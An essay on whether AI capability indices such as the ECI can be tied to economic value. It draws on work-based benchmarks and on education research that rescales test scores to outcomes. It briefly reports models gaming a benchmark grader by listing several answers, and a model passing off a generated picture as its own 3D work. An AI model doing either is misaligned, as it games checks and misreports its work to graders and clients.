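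The kind of output probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects that evaluators could inspect in a web browser, which favoured design, video and sound. Brand and Burnham note that models are generally weaker at these than at text. In the first round, evaluators marked 46% of the AI's deliverables as poor quality and 36% as incomplete; one video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

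The three percentages also measure different things. The 74% on GDPval is the share of comparisons with human experts' work that the AI won or tied, not the share of tasks it can do. Two equally good experts would each win or tie at least half of their comparisons with each other. An AI's report can beat a human report that a client would send back, or lose to an excellent one and still be useful. The Decoder suspects that neat layouts also sway the graders, since the models' results varied a lot by file format.

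On APEX-Agents, a model's score depends heavily on the scoring rule. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model when the test came out, completed 24% of tasks on a single attempt. It met 39.5% of the criteria, completed 37% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, and completed 13% on all eight. An employer who can't check the work should look at the 13% figure, while one who only needs a good first draft might prefer the 39.5% figure. The tasks were also tried on leading models and made harder as they were being written, which lowered all four figures by an unknown amount.

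Scores also depend on the tools the testers provide. The first models on the Remote Labor Index had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the testers improved the setup, so poor tools were not the main problem. Later models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) warns that its APEX-Agents scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because it used different tools and less reasoning effort.

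### The same gain on three tests

By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 21.25% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Scale Labs, which runs the grading. GPT-6 Astra was one project behind, at 20.83%. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* listed Gemini 4 Argon as the leader on APEX-Agents, with 82.4%. The best GDPval score in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) was 84.9%, for GPT-5.5. OpenAI left GDPval out of its tables when it launched Astra.

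The Remote Labor Index allows the most direct comparison with the ECI. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Astra are spaced 3.5 to 3.8 ECI points apart, and they completed 10, 15, 38 and 50 of the 240 projects, respectively. Three nearly equal ECI steps thus came with gains of 5, 23 and 12 projects. Part of the 23-project gain may come from a larger computing budget, since the testers allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and GPT-5.5 only $50. The ECI scores are also uncertain by a few points, so the true steps may be less equal than these scores suggest.

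The next table compares all three tests. It starts with the best models of February 2026 and ends with the best later model that has both scores. The last two columns are calculated.

| Test | Models | ECI | Score | Percentage points per ECI point | Change in the odds of success per five ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 | 155 → 158.7 | 74% → 84.9% | 2.9 | 2.5x |
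| APEX-Agents | Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1 | 155 → 164 | 30% → 68.6% | 4.3 | 2.5x |
| Remote Labor Index | Opus 4.6 to Astra | 155 → 166 | 4.2% → 20.8% | 1.5 | 2.3x |

APEX-Agents scores rose almost three times as fast as Remote Labor Index scores in percentage points. Measured in odds, however, scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index all rose at about the same rate, somewhat more slowly than on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The tests of real work may therefore behave like ordinary benchmarks of different difficulty. If so, a model would need an ECI score of about 149 to reach 50% on GDPval, 160 on APEX-Agents and 174 on the Remote Labor Index. A five-point ECI gain would then add the most percentage points on whichever test the model scores closest to 50%.

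The close agreement is partly luck. The GDPval score rose nine percentage points between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4, which are 1.5 ECI points apart, but only two percentage points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which are 2.2 ECI points apart. It's unclear how high a GDPval score can go, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the human's work.

The APEX-Agents figures come from two versions of the test. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that some models had learned to give several answers to a question with only one right answer. The old grader checked only whether the right answer was among them. In September, Mercor replaced the grader, cut the test to 240 tasks and clarified many of them. The new grader lowered some older models' scores by more than 20%, but the clearer tasks raised scores overall, so part of the rise from 30% to 68.6%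 comes from changes to the test, not better models.

Grading by people avoids some of these problems, but it is slow and expensive. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, which had passed 3.3% of the time. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human evaluators scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly exaggerated the gap between old and new ones. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a view of its crude 3D model, and an evaluator had to open the model to notice the substitution.

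### Counting fees instead of tasks

A simple success rate gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $10,000 architectural project, so Mazeika and colleagues also add up the original fees for the projects an AI completes, which they call dollars earned. The fees for the whole set total $143,991. Manus, the best AI agent at launch, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720, or 1.2% of the fees. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (five versus four) but earned less ($858 versus $1,180).

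A second measure, "autoflation", is the fall in the cost of completing the whole set when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each project:

autoflation = 1 − (cost with the cheapest method for each project / cost with people only)

In a hypothetical example, five projects cost $200 each and five cost $800 each, for a total of $5,000. Using AI costs $20 for each project it can complete.

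| Model | $200 projects completed | $800 projects completed | Share of projects | Share of fees | Autoflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 50% | 20% | 18% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 40% | 40% | 38% |
| C | 5 | 1 | 60% | 36% | 34% |

Model A completes half of the projects but earns a fifth of the fees. Model B completes fewer projects but earns twice as much. Model C completes one more project than A, and that project adds 16 percentage points to its share of the fees.

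Unlike a point on an abstract index, each percentage point on the Remote Labor Index's fee measure represents a fixed amount of money, $1,440 of past fees. But a few expensive projects can strongly affect the score. A single $10,000 project is worth 7% of the total, as much as 50 projects at the median fee. A model could therefore improve at most kinds of work and barely raise its score, or raise it a lot by completing one large project.

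Patwardhan and colleagues estimate what a GDPval task costs an employer by multiplying the hours it takes by the median wage in the occupation. The Remote Labor Index instead uses the fees that clients agreed to pay freelancers, which come to only about $22 an hour. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average 29-hour project.

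### Weighting by how common the work is

Another approach weights ordinary benchmarks by what people in an occupation do. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, finance and healthcare. Each weights abilities by how often they come up in the field's tasks. Legal knowledge counts for 30% of the legal index, and avoiding invented cases and statutes for 15%. Using business software counts for 5% in law but 35% in strategy and operations.

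How much a step adds to an index can depend heavily on the weights. GPT-6 Astra is five ECI points above GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41% on AutomationBench, a test of such software tasks, while Sol scored 18%. If the version that Artificial Analysis uses showed the same gain, it would add about eight points to the operations index but only one to the legal index.

An overall average can hide differences between occupations, as the general ECI does for programming. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both completed about 18% of the original APEX-Agents tasks, but GPT-5 did better at banking (27% against 19%) and Gemini 3 Pro at law (24% against 15%).

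Weighting by frequency does not account for value, since a lawyer may read a hundred routine clauses for every one that could ruin a deal. A weighted average also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which bottlenecks often prevent in real work. A weighted index is a better guide for choosing a model than an unweighted one, but its points still have no fixed value in hours or money.

### The cost of a successful task

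Firms can measure success in their own work. In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar recommends dividing the full cost of a type of work by the number of tasks that meet the required standard. The full cost includes employees' time, checking, repeated attempts and corrections.

Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and a better one costs $4 and succeeds 80% of the time. Counting only the models' prices, a successful task costs $2 with the first and $5 with the second. If a person also spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt, the costs rise to $22 and $17.50, making the second model cheaper per successful task.

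Further improvement saves less money as the success rate rises. With the $1 model, going from 50% to 60% would save $3.67 per successful task, while going from 90% to 100% would save only $1.22, if someone still checks every output. The firm would save more once the model was reliable enough to use without checking.

OpenAI sells expensive models, so it has an interest in drawing attention away from their price, but the arithmetic is sound. The main limitation is that each firm defines success for itself. A firm can use the measure to decide whether to switch models, but figures from different firms can't easily be combined into a general scale.

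### Is a test task the same as a job?

People at work often have to find out what the task is before they can do it. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval skips this step, and found that models did worse when the instructions contained less context. APEX-Agents addresses the problem by hiding necessary details in emails and other files. In the revised version, GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of its attempts, though it scored much higher on a task when it did. Scale AI, which developed the Remote Labor Index with the Center for AI Safety, chose freelance work because such projects are self-contained. That makes the test more realistic for freelancing but leaves out projects that require teamwork or conversations with the client.

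These omitted activities take up a lot of working time. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent only 47% of their time on the core activities that the test draws on. Meetings and other communication took up 28%.

Fees are also an imperfect measure of value. A $200 logo might help build a successful brand or never be used, and its price depends on how many designers compete for the job. Mazeika and colleagues argue for using fees because fees come from actual transactions. That is a reasonable argument for preferring them to an expert's guess, but it doesn't show that a client gains three times as much from a $600 project as from a $200 one.

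Prices would also change if AI could do the work. Once several companies offer a $200 project for $20, nobody can earn $200 from it, so a score based on the old fees overstates what AI would bring in. Autoflation avoids this by measuring the fall in price, much as a consumer price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. But a fixed basket misses changes in what people buy, such as when a shop that used to commission one video a year orders fifty at the lower price.

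Even a perfect score would not mean that AI had replaced the people who do these jobs. Brand and Burnham expect AI to change the work instead, with professionals spending more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Epoch AI's polling suggests that people who use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task. Patwardhan and colleagues reply that new technologies can take decades to spread, so a test of ability can give a warning long before employment or GDP figures do.

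Mazeika and colleagues also argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having been trained specifically for the test, would probably have skills general enough to take over new jobs as they appear. Unlike a calculator, such an AI might be able to do the jobs that the workers it replaced move into. But this argument applies only to scores near 100%, and the best model scores 21%. It also assumes that an AI able to do the tested work would have the skills needed for the excluded work, such as dealing with clients.

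### Running a real business

Andon Café is a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. Epoch AI calls it a favourite among attempts to test whether AI can do messy, open-ended jobs, and expects more tests like it, perhaps as repeated case studies. A café avoids several of the problems above because nobody gives the agent a complete brief, it has to deal with suppliers and customers, and its income and costs are in current prices.

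A single case can show that something is possible. If an agent kept a café open for a year without people quietly correcting its mistakes, AI could evidently run at least one café. A failure can also be informative when the records show its cause, such as repeated orders for the wrong stock.

Profit is harder to interpret. It depends on the rent, location and weather, and some customers may come because an AI is in charge. Without a similar café run by a human, we can't tell whether the agent did well or badly. One success in one attempt is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%, and ten successes in ten attempts would raise that lower limit only to 69%.

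To learn what a step on the ECI is worth to such a business, an operator would have to run several cafés and randomly assign them models with different scores. Switching models within one café every few weeks would be cheaper and keep the location the same, but each new model would start with the suppliers, customers and mistakes left by the previous one.

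## Can an existing index be rescaled to match outcomes?

Building tests from paid work is slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to keep an existing test and rescale its scores so that equal score differences predict equal differences in an outcome people care about. Economists of education have worked on this method, called outcome anchoring, for about twenty years. They face the same problem as the builders of AI indices, because school tests also rank pupils more reliably than they measure the distances between them.

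### A gap that depends on the scale

White pupils in the United States have higher average test scores than Black pupils, and researchers disagree about when this gap appears. Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt found a modest gap at the start of kindergarten that widened quickly over the next few years. Bond and Lang (2012) asked in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* whether the gap in the children's skills had grown or the test scale only made it appear to grow.

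Their simplest example is a test of three skills that children learn in a fixed order. There are two groups of two pupils. In the first group, one pupil has mastered none of the skills and the other has mastered two. In the second group, one pupil has mastered one skill and the other has mastered two. A year later, every child has learned one more. The gap between the groups' averages is half a skill in both years. But in the first year the groups differ only in how many pupils have the first skill, and in the second year only in how many have the second. If the first skill is reading English and the second is reading Latin, most people would say that the gap has shrunk. If the first is reciting the alphabet and the second is reading, they would say that it has grown.

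Bond and Lang then looked for the rescalings of a real reading test that would make the gap grow the most and the least while keeping the scores in the same order. The table gives the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out all pupils' scores are.

| Scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Chosen for the most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 |
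| Chosen for the least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Chosen to link kindergarten scores to an earlier test | 0.24 | 0.19 |

All four scales rank the pupils in the same order. The two extreme ones may seem implausible because they have long stretches where extra marks add almost nothing to the score. The last scale is much closer to the original, and Bond and Lang had a sensible reason for choosing it, which was to make the kindergarten scores agree as closely as possible with a vocabulary test taken before age four. The gap still shrinks slightly on that scale. In a second survey, the gap grew on every scale they tried, but the increase ranged from 0.05 to 0.64 standard deviations.

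### Converting scores into years of schooling

One way to rescale an index is to take its spacing from an outcome that has its own units. Cunha and Heckman did this in 2008, and *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation* (Cunha, Heckman and Schennach, 2010) also did it, for test scores in a model of how children acquire skills. Cunha and colleagues wanted to know at what age help does the most good, which requires comparing gains in early and later childhood. They conclude that for some disadvantaged children, and some outcomes, it is best to invest relatively more in the later years. Stretching the scores of older children could change that conclusion, so the scale needs some justification from outside the test.

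Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, applied this idea to the test-score gap between Black and white children. The survey had followed 3,853 of the children past the age of 22 and recorded how much schooling they had completed. For each score in each grade, Bond and Lang averaged the years of schooling that pupils with that score eventually completed, and replaced the score with this average. In their illustration, a score of 11 becomes 10.6 years and a score of 12 becomes 10.8. They then converted the scores of the full sample of more than 7,000 children and compared the two groups' averages. A difference of 0.2 years on the new scale predicts the same difference in schooling for weak and strong pupils, and in every grade.

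The conversion makes the gap between two groups' average scores too small. A pupil with a very high score is probably good at the subject but was probably also lucky on the day, so the average schooling of all pupils with that score is closer to the overall average than the score suggests. The conversion adjusts for this, which is right when predicting a single pupil's schooling. But good and bad luck cancel out in the average of a large group, so the difference between two groups' averages needs no such adjustment.

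In the simplest case, the correction is a division:

corrected gap = measured gap / β, where β = variance of true achievement / (variance of true achievement + variance of luck)

If luck accounts for half of the variation in scores, β is 0.5, and a true gap of one year shows up as half a year.

Nobody can observe true achievement, so Bond and Lang had to estimate β indirectly. They used the schooling each pupil completed as a stand-in for achievement, but schooling also depends on later events, such as an illness or an unusually good teacher. To remove the effect of those events, they assigned each pupil the average final schooling of all the other pupils with the same score on an earlier test, usually from two years before. This average reflects lasting achievement, but it should be unrelated to the pupil's luck on the later test or to later events in that pupil's life. If pupils who differ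 on this average by a certain amount differ by a full year in actual schooling but by only 0.4 years on the converted scale, then β is 0.4.

The correction removes the apparent growth of the gap, here in years of predicted schooling.

| Test | Kindergarten | Third grade | Seventh grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, uncorrected | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Reading, corrected | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Maths, uncorrected | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
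| Maths, corrected | 1.24 | 1.02 | 0.89 |

The implied β for reading rises from about 0.3 in kindergarten to 0.8 in seventh grade. Most of the variation in the kindergarten reading scores was noise, and the gap seemed to grow because the test became more accurate as the children got older. The estimates for the youngest children are rough, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 1.68 years for kindergarten reading. But Bond and Lang got narrower intervals when they combined all the tests, and the gap was again roughly constant.

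A constant gap on this scale shows only that Black pupils later did about as well as their early scores predicted. What happens after kindergarten could still matter. If children with low early scores go on to worse schools, the scale includes the effect of those schools in the early score.

### Giving each question its own weight

Bond and Lang kept the test's total score and changed the spacing between scores. Nielsen (2019), in *Test Questions, Economic Outcomes, and Inequality*, instead rescored the test from its individual questions. He used 105 maths and reading questions that about 10,000 young Americans had answered around 1980, and weighted each by how well it predicted a later outcome, given the person's other answers. On a wage scale, a question that future high earners tend to get right and others tend to get wrong gets a large weight, even if it is easy.

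The weights depend heavily on the outcome. Questions that predicted who would finish college were no better or worse than average at predicting who would finish high school. This method can change people's ranking, unlike Bond and Lang's conversion. Some people moved by 10 to 20 percentile points or more.

On the standard scale, the gap between white and Black test-takers was about one standard deviation. Nielsen used the same answers from the same people but anchored the questions to wages at age 30 or to lifetime earnings, and the gap was 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations larger. Anchoring the questions to college completion instead made the gap in maths 0.2 standard deviations smaller than on the standard scale.

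*The Variance of Achievement Increases During Childhood* (Nielsen, 2023), a preliminary draft, applied the method to younger children. Between kindergarten and eighth grade, the spread of achievement grew by about 50% on scales anchored to schooling and by up to 400% on those anchored to income and wages at 25. Researchers usually set the spread to 1 in every grade, which hides this growth. A programme that raises scores by a tenth of a standard deviation would then seem equally effective at age six and at thirteen, though the later gain would predict a much larger rise in income.

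Even the direction of such a trend can depend on the scale. *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* (Schulz and Nicewander, 1997) points out that children's scores spread out with age on scales based on age or school grade. But on scales built with item response theory, the method behind the ECI, the spread had stayed constant or shrunk.

### The outcome decides which steps are equal

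A scale can be linearly related to two outcomes only if the outcomes are linearly related to each other. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) cites Frederic Lord's related 1953 result that no single scale of ability can be linearly related to the scores on every test of that ability.

Choosing an outcome therefore means choosing which steps to call equal. On Bond and Lang's scale, the tenth year of school counts the same as the sixteenth. When they replaced years of schooling with the average logarithm of earnings for people with that much schooling, the gap stayed roughly constant across grades but looked larger than the difference in years had suggested. Jacob and Rothstein (2016), in *The Measurement of Student Ability in Modern Assessment Systems*, add that neither scale necessarily matches how much a child knows on the day of the test, or how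 much effort it takes to teach that knowledge. They call anchoring promising but not yet ready for broad use.

Studies that rescale test scores to the same outcome can still disagree. Bond and Lang found a roughly constant racial gap in predicted schooling, but in Nielsen's 2023 draft the gap grows by 0.27 years, or 78%, between the start of school and eighth grade. Both used the same survey and the same family of tests. Nielsen worked from answers to individual questions and estimated the noise differently, but it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

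### Three AI models on three scales

With invented figures, the same procedure is easy to apply to an AI index. Suppose three models score 140, 150 and 160. They bring in $1 billion, $4 billion and $16 billion a year, and complete 20%, 60% and 70% of the tasks at a company. The table keeps the first and last scores at 140 and 160 and changes the middle one to match each outcome.

| Original score | Anchored to revenue in dollars | Anchored to percentage growth in revenue | Anchored to tasks completed |
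|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 150 | 144 | 150 | 156 |
| 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

One developer moves from the first model to the second, and another from the second to the third. The second developer makes four times as much progress as the first when measured by revenue, but only a quarter as much when measured by tasks. Their progress is equal only in percentage growth, which is calculated from the same revenue figures. An investor, a manager and an economist could each have good reason to choose a different measure.

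Two papers from the summer of 2026 come close to anchoring AI benchmarks to economic outcomes, but both predict scores on another test, OpenAI's GDPval, which measures performance on professional work. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) predicts models' GDPval scores from a few broad abilities estimated from other benchmarks, and accounts for 88% of the variation among models left out of the fitting. The most useful predictor was agentic ability, or skill at tasks that take many actions. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) introduces cheap benchmarks based on work in American occupations, and finds that they predict GDPval scores by occupation better than general benchmarks do.

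Both results fit Nielsen's finding that the questions which best measure general ability may not best predict a particular outcome. An index weighted to predict professional work would presumably give more weight to agentic tests than a general index does. But a high GDPval score means graders liked a document, so we would still need a second conversion to translate the score into money or working hours.

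### Is money the best anchor?

In August 2026, Epoch AI suggested that an extra point at the frontier of its index, the ECI, might translate into revenue, but it presented this as a hope, not a finding. A faster rise in the index would be easier to interpret if each point had a known economic value. The AI Futures Project's formula, in which revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points, is an early attempt at such a conversion.

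A frontier model's revenue would depend partly on its score and partly on being the first to reach that score. The first model to reach 160 can sell at a high price, but a model that reaches 160 when rivals are at 166 may have to sell for much less.

A single index is possible because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI considers two explanations for this. Models may have some underlying general ability, as people seem to, or developers may work on many fields at once, for example by buying training data for each. If the second explanation is right, a one-point gain on the index combines separate improvements that depend on what developers chose to work on that year. The revenue associated with a point could then change whenever developers turned to something else.

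Money is still arguably the least bad anchor. If a customer pays $50 more a month for a better model, the price shows roughly what the improvement is worth to that customer, even if people disagree about what capability is. Most people would also see immediately why a doubling of unemployment matters, while an ECI score of 300 would need a long explanation. And if AI changes the world as much as many researchers expect, the effects should eventually show up in what people produce, buy and earn.

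But economic measures can diverge as much as benchmarks do. AI revenue has grown many times over while effects on employment remain hard to find, so an index anchored to jobs would have barely moved. Some benefits aren't recorded in economic accounts, such as when a programmer uses the time saved to have an easier day. Prices also leave out harm to third parties, so an index anchored to sales would count a tool for fraud as progress. For cyber risk, the cost of attacks or the price of insurance would be a better anchor than revenue. Even total software spending is hard to compare over time when half of the products are new.

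These objections count against using revenue to measure everything AI does, but they are weaker if the aim is only to estimate what a better model is worth to the people who pay for it.

### What pupils have and models lack

For most tests and grades, Bond and Lang knew the final schooling of about 1,500 pupils. Many pupils had the same or similar scores, so much of the luck in their later lives averaged out. At the frontier of AI, only one model, sold by one company, may have a given score. If that company has an excellent sales team, the team's skill becomes part of the value assigned to that score. Only a few models set a new record each year, so many different curves would fit them equally well.

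Pupils in the same grade also get different scores in the same year, so differences in their later schooling can't just reflect the passage of time. For frontier models, the effect of capability is hard to separate from the effect of time, as it was in the revenue formula. Comparing models with the *same* score at different dates would help. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and a small, cheap model will eventually reach 150 too. If the two bring in very different amounts of revenue, the score alone doesn't determine revenue.

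Researchers can also follow the same pupil from a kindergarten test until they leave school 12 or 16 years later. A model stays on sale for perhaps a year before a successor replaces it, and its sales depend on when that successor arrives. Its effects are also spread across thousands of firms. A program written with Claude Opus 4.5 might earn money long after Anthropic retires the model, and no record would link that income to the model.

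School tests can stay the same for decades. Nielsen could combine answers collected between 1986 and 2014 because the survey asked the same questions in every round and at every age. AI benchmarks rarely last that long, so a score of 150 may be based on different tests by the time its economic effects are visible. Each large revision of the index would require a new conversion from scores to outcomes.

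New frontier models also fall outside the range in which anyone has observed outcomes. Bond and Lang's 2012 study had a milder version of this problem. About 18% of third graders scored above the best kindergarten score, so a scale fitted to kindergarten had to be extended for them. In AI, the problem arises with each new frontier model. A conversion based on models scoring up to 166 would be least reliable for the next model, which is the one people most want to know about.

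Noise in the index flattens a fitted curve, just as luck in a school test does. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a typical error of about two points. The scores of the leading models of 2026 have a standard deviation of about four points, so such errors would account for a quarter of the variation among them, and a curve fitted to those models would be about a quarter too flat. The effect would be small for a curve fitted to the whole range since GPT-4. Nielsen corrected for noise by splitting the test questions into two halves and using the scale from one half to estimate the noise in the other. Epoch AI could do the same with its benchmarks, but the errors in the two halves would have to be independent, which is doubtful if a developer trained its model with benchmarks from both halves in mind.

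### When the conversion goes out of date

An anchored scale can change even if the test and the test-takers' knowledge stay the same. Jacob and Rothstein imagine a programme that helps struggling teenagers stay in school. It would raise the average schooling of people who had low kindergarten scores, and so raise the anchored value of those scores.

AI products could have the same effect. If someone writes software that catches most of a weak model's mistakes, models at 140 become more valuable and the step from 140 to 150 becomes smaller, even though neither model has changed. A price cut can shift a revenue scale in the same way.

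Researchers often have to accept this risk because outcomes take so long to appear. *The Income–Achievement Gap and Adult Outcome Inequality* (Nielsen, 2025) studies how the achievement gap between American teenagers from rich and poor households changed between 1980 and 1997. It estimates that the gap narrowed by the equivalent of $30,000 to $50,000 in lifetime income. The conversion into dollars is based on the 1980 group, so it assumes that a given level of achievement led to about the same lifetime income for the 1997 group. That may be a fair approximation over 17 years of schooling and work. In AI, the same assumption could fail within months, since the leading company's revenue can grow tenfold in under two years.

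Anchoring also relies on correlation. A question gets a high weight if people who answer it correctly later do well, even if the skill it tests did nothing to help them. If the best-known companies happened to put a lot of effort into competition mathematics, an index anchored to revenue might give mathematics a high weight even though few customers needed it. Developers who then trained their models for mathematics benchmarks would raise their scores without earning more revenue.

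### Less ambitious uses of the scale

Jacob and Rothstein recommend that researchers at least check whether their conclusions hold under modest changes to the scale, such as taking the logarithm or the exponential of every score. This check needs no data on outcomes, and it can change which of two gains on the ECI looks larger. GPT-5 scores 24 points more than GPT-4, and GPT-5.2 Pro scores five more than GPT-5. The first step is larger on the ECI's own scale and on a logarithmic one. But on a scale that doubles every five points, as the time horizon roughly does, GPT-4 would score 1, GPT-5 about 28 and GPT-5.2 Pro about 56, making the second step slightly larger.

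Another proposal is to mark human levels on the index, such as the score at which a model matches a trained beginner, an average professional or a leading specialist. Unlike outcome anchoring, this aims to show how a model compares with people. That may be what a manager or a regulator wants to know, but it doesn't make the steps between the marks equal in value. An index would also need separate marks for each field, because a model could match professionals at drafting contracts and still be far below them at editing video.

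### Data that would help

The most useful data would come from randomly assigning models with different scores to people who do the same work with the same tools. Merali's trial randomly assigned 13 models, but only for single short tasks in a chat window. AI developers could do this at a much larger scale, because they can already send a random share of requests to a different model. They could then record whether users accept the answer, how much they change it and whether they come back with the same problem.

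Testing whether two steps are equal takes more data than testing whether one step helps. Suppose users accept about 60% of answers, and a five-point gain on the index raises that rate by three percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, a developer would need about 4,200 tasks for each of two models. To test whether the next five points add six percentage points instead of three, it would need three models and about 12,500 tasks for each. That is a large sample for an academic trial but a very small one for a company with millions of users.

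Usage records from the days around a model switch would be the next best evidence. When a developer retires a model, customers have to move to a newer one on a date they didn't choose. The users, their tools and their habits stay nearly the same over those few days, so a sudden change in spending or in the amount of accepted work would probably come from the model. The comparison works best if the price and the product don't change on the same day. It would miss benefits that appear only after people reorganise their work.

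Each switch between models covers one part of the scale, so researchers could combine records of several switches, such as one from 145 to 150 and another from 150 to 156, to trace the response curve for that outcome. Developers hold most of these records and have an interest in showing that their newest model is worth its price, so outside researchers would need access to them under rules that protect customers' privacy. If developers kept a few old models running, researchers could also repeat the same comparison every year to see how quickly the value of a fixed step changes as tools, habits and prices change.
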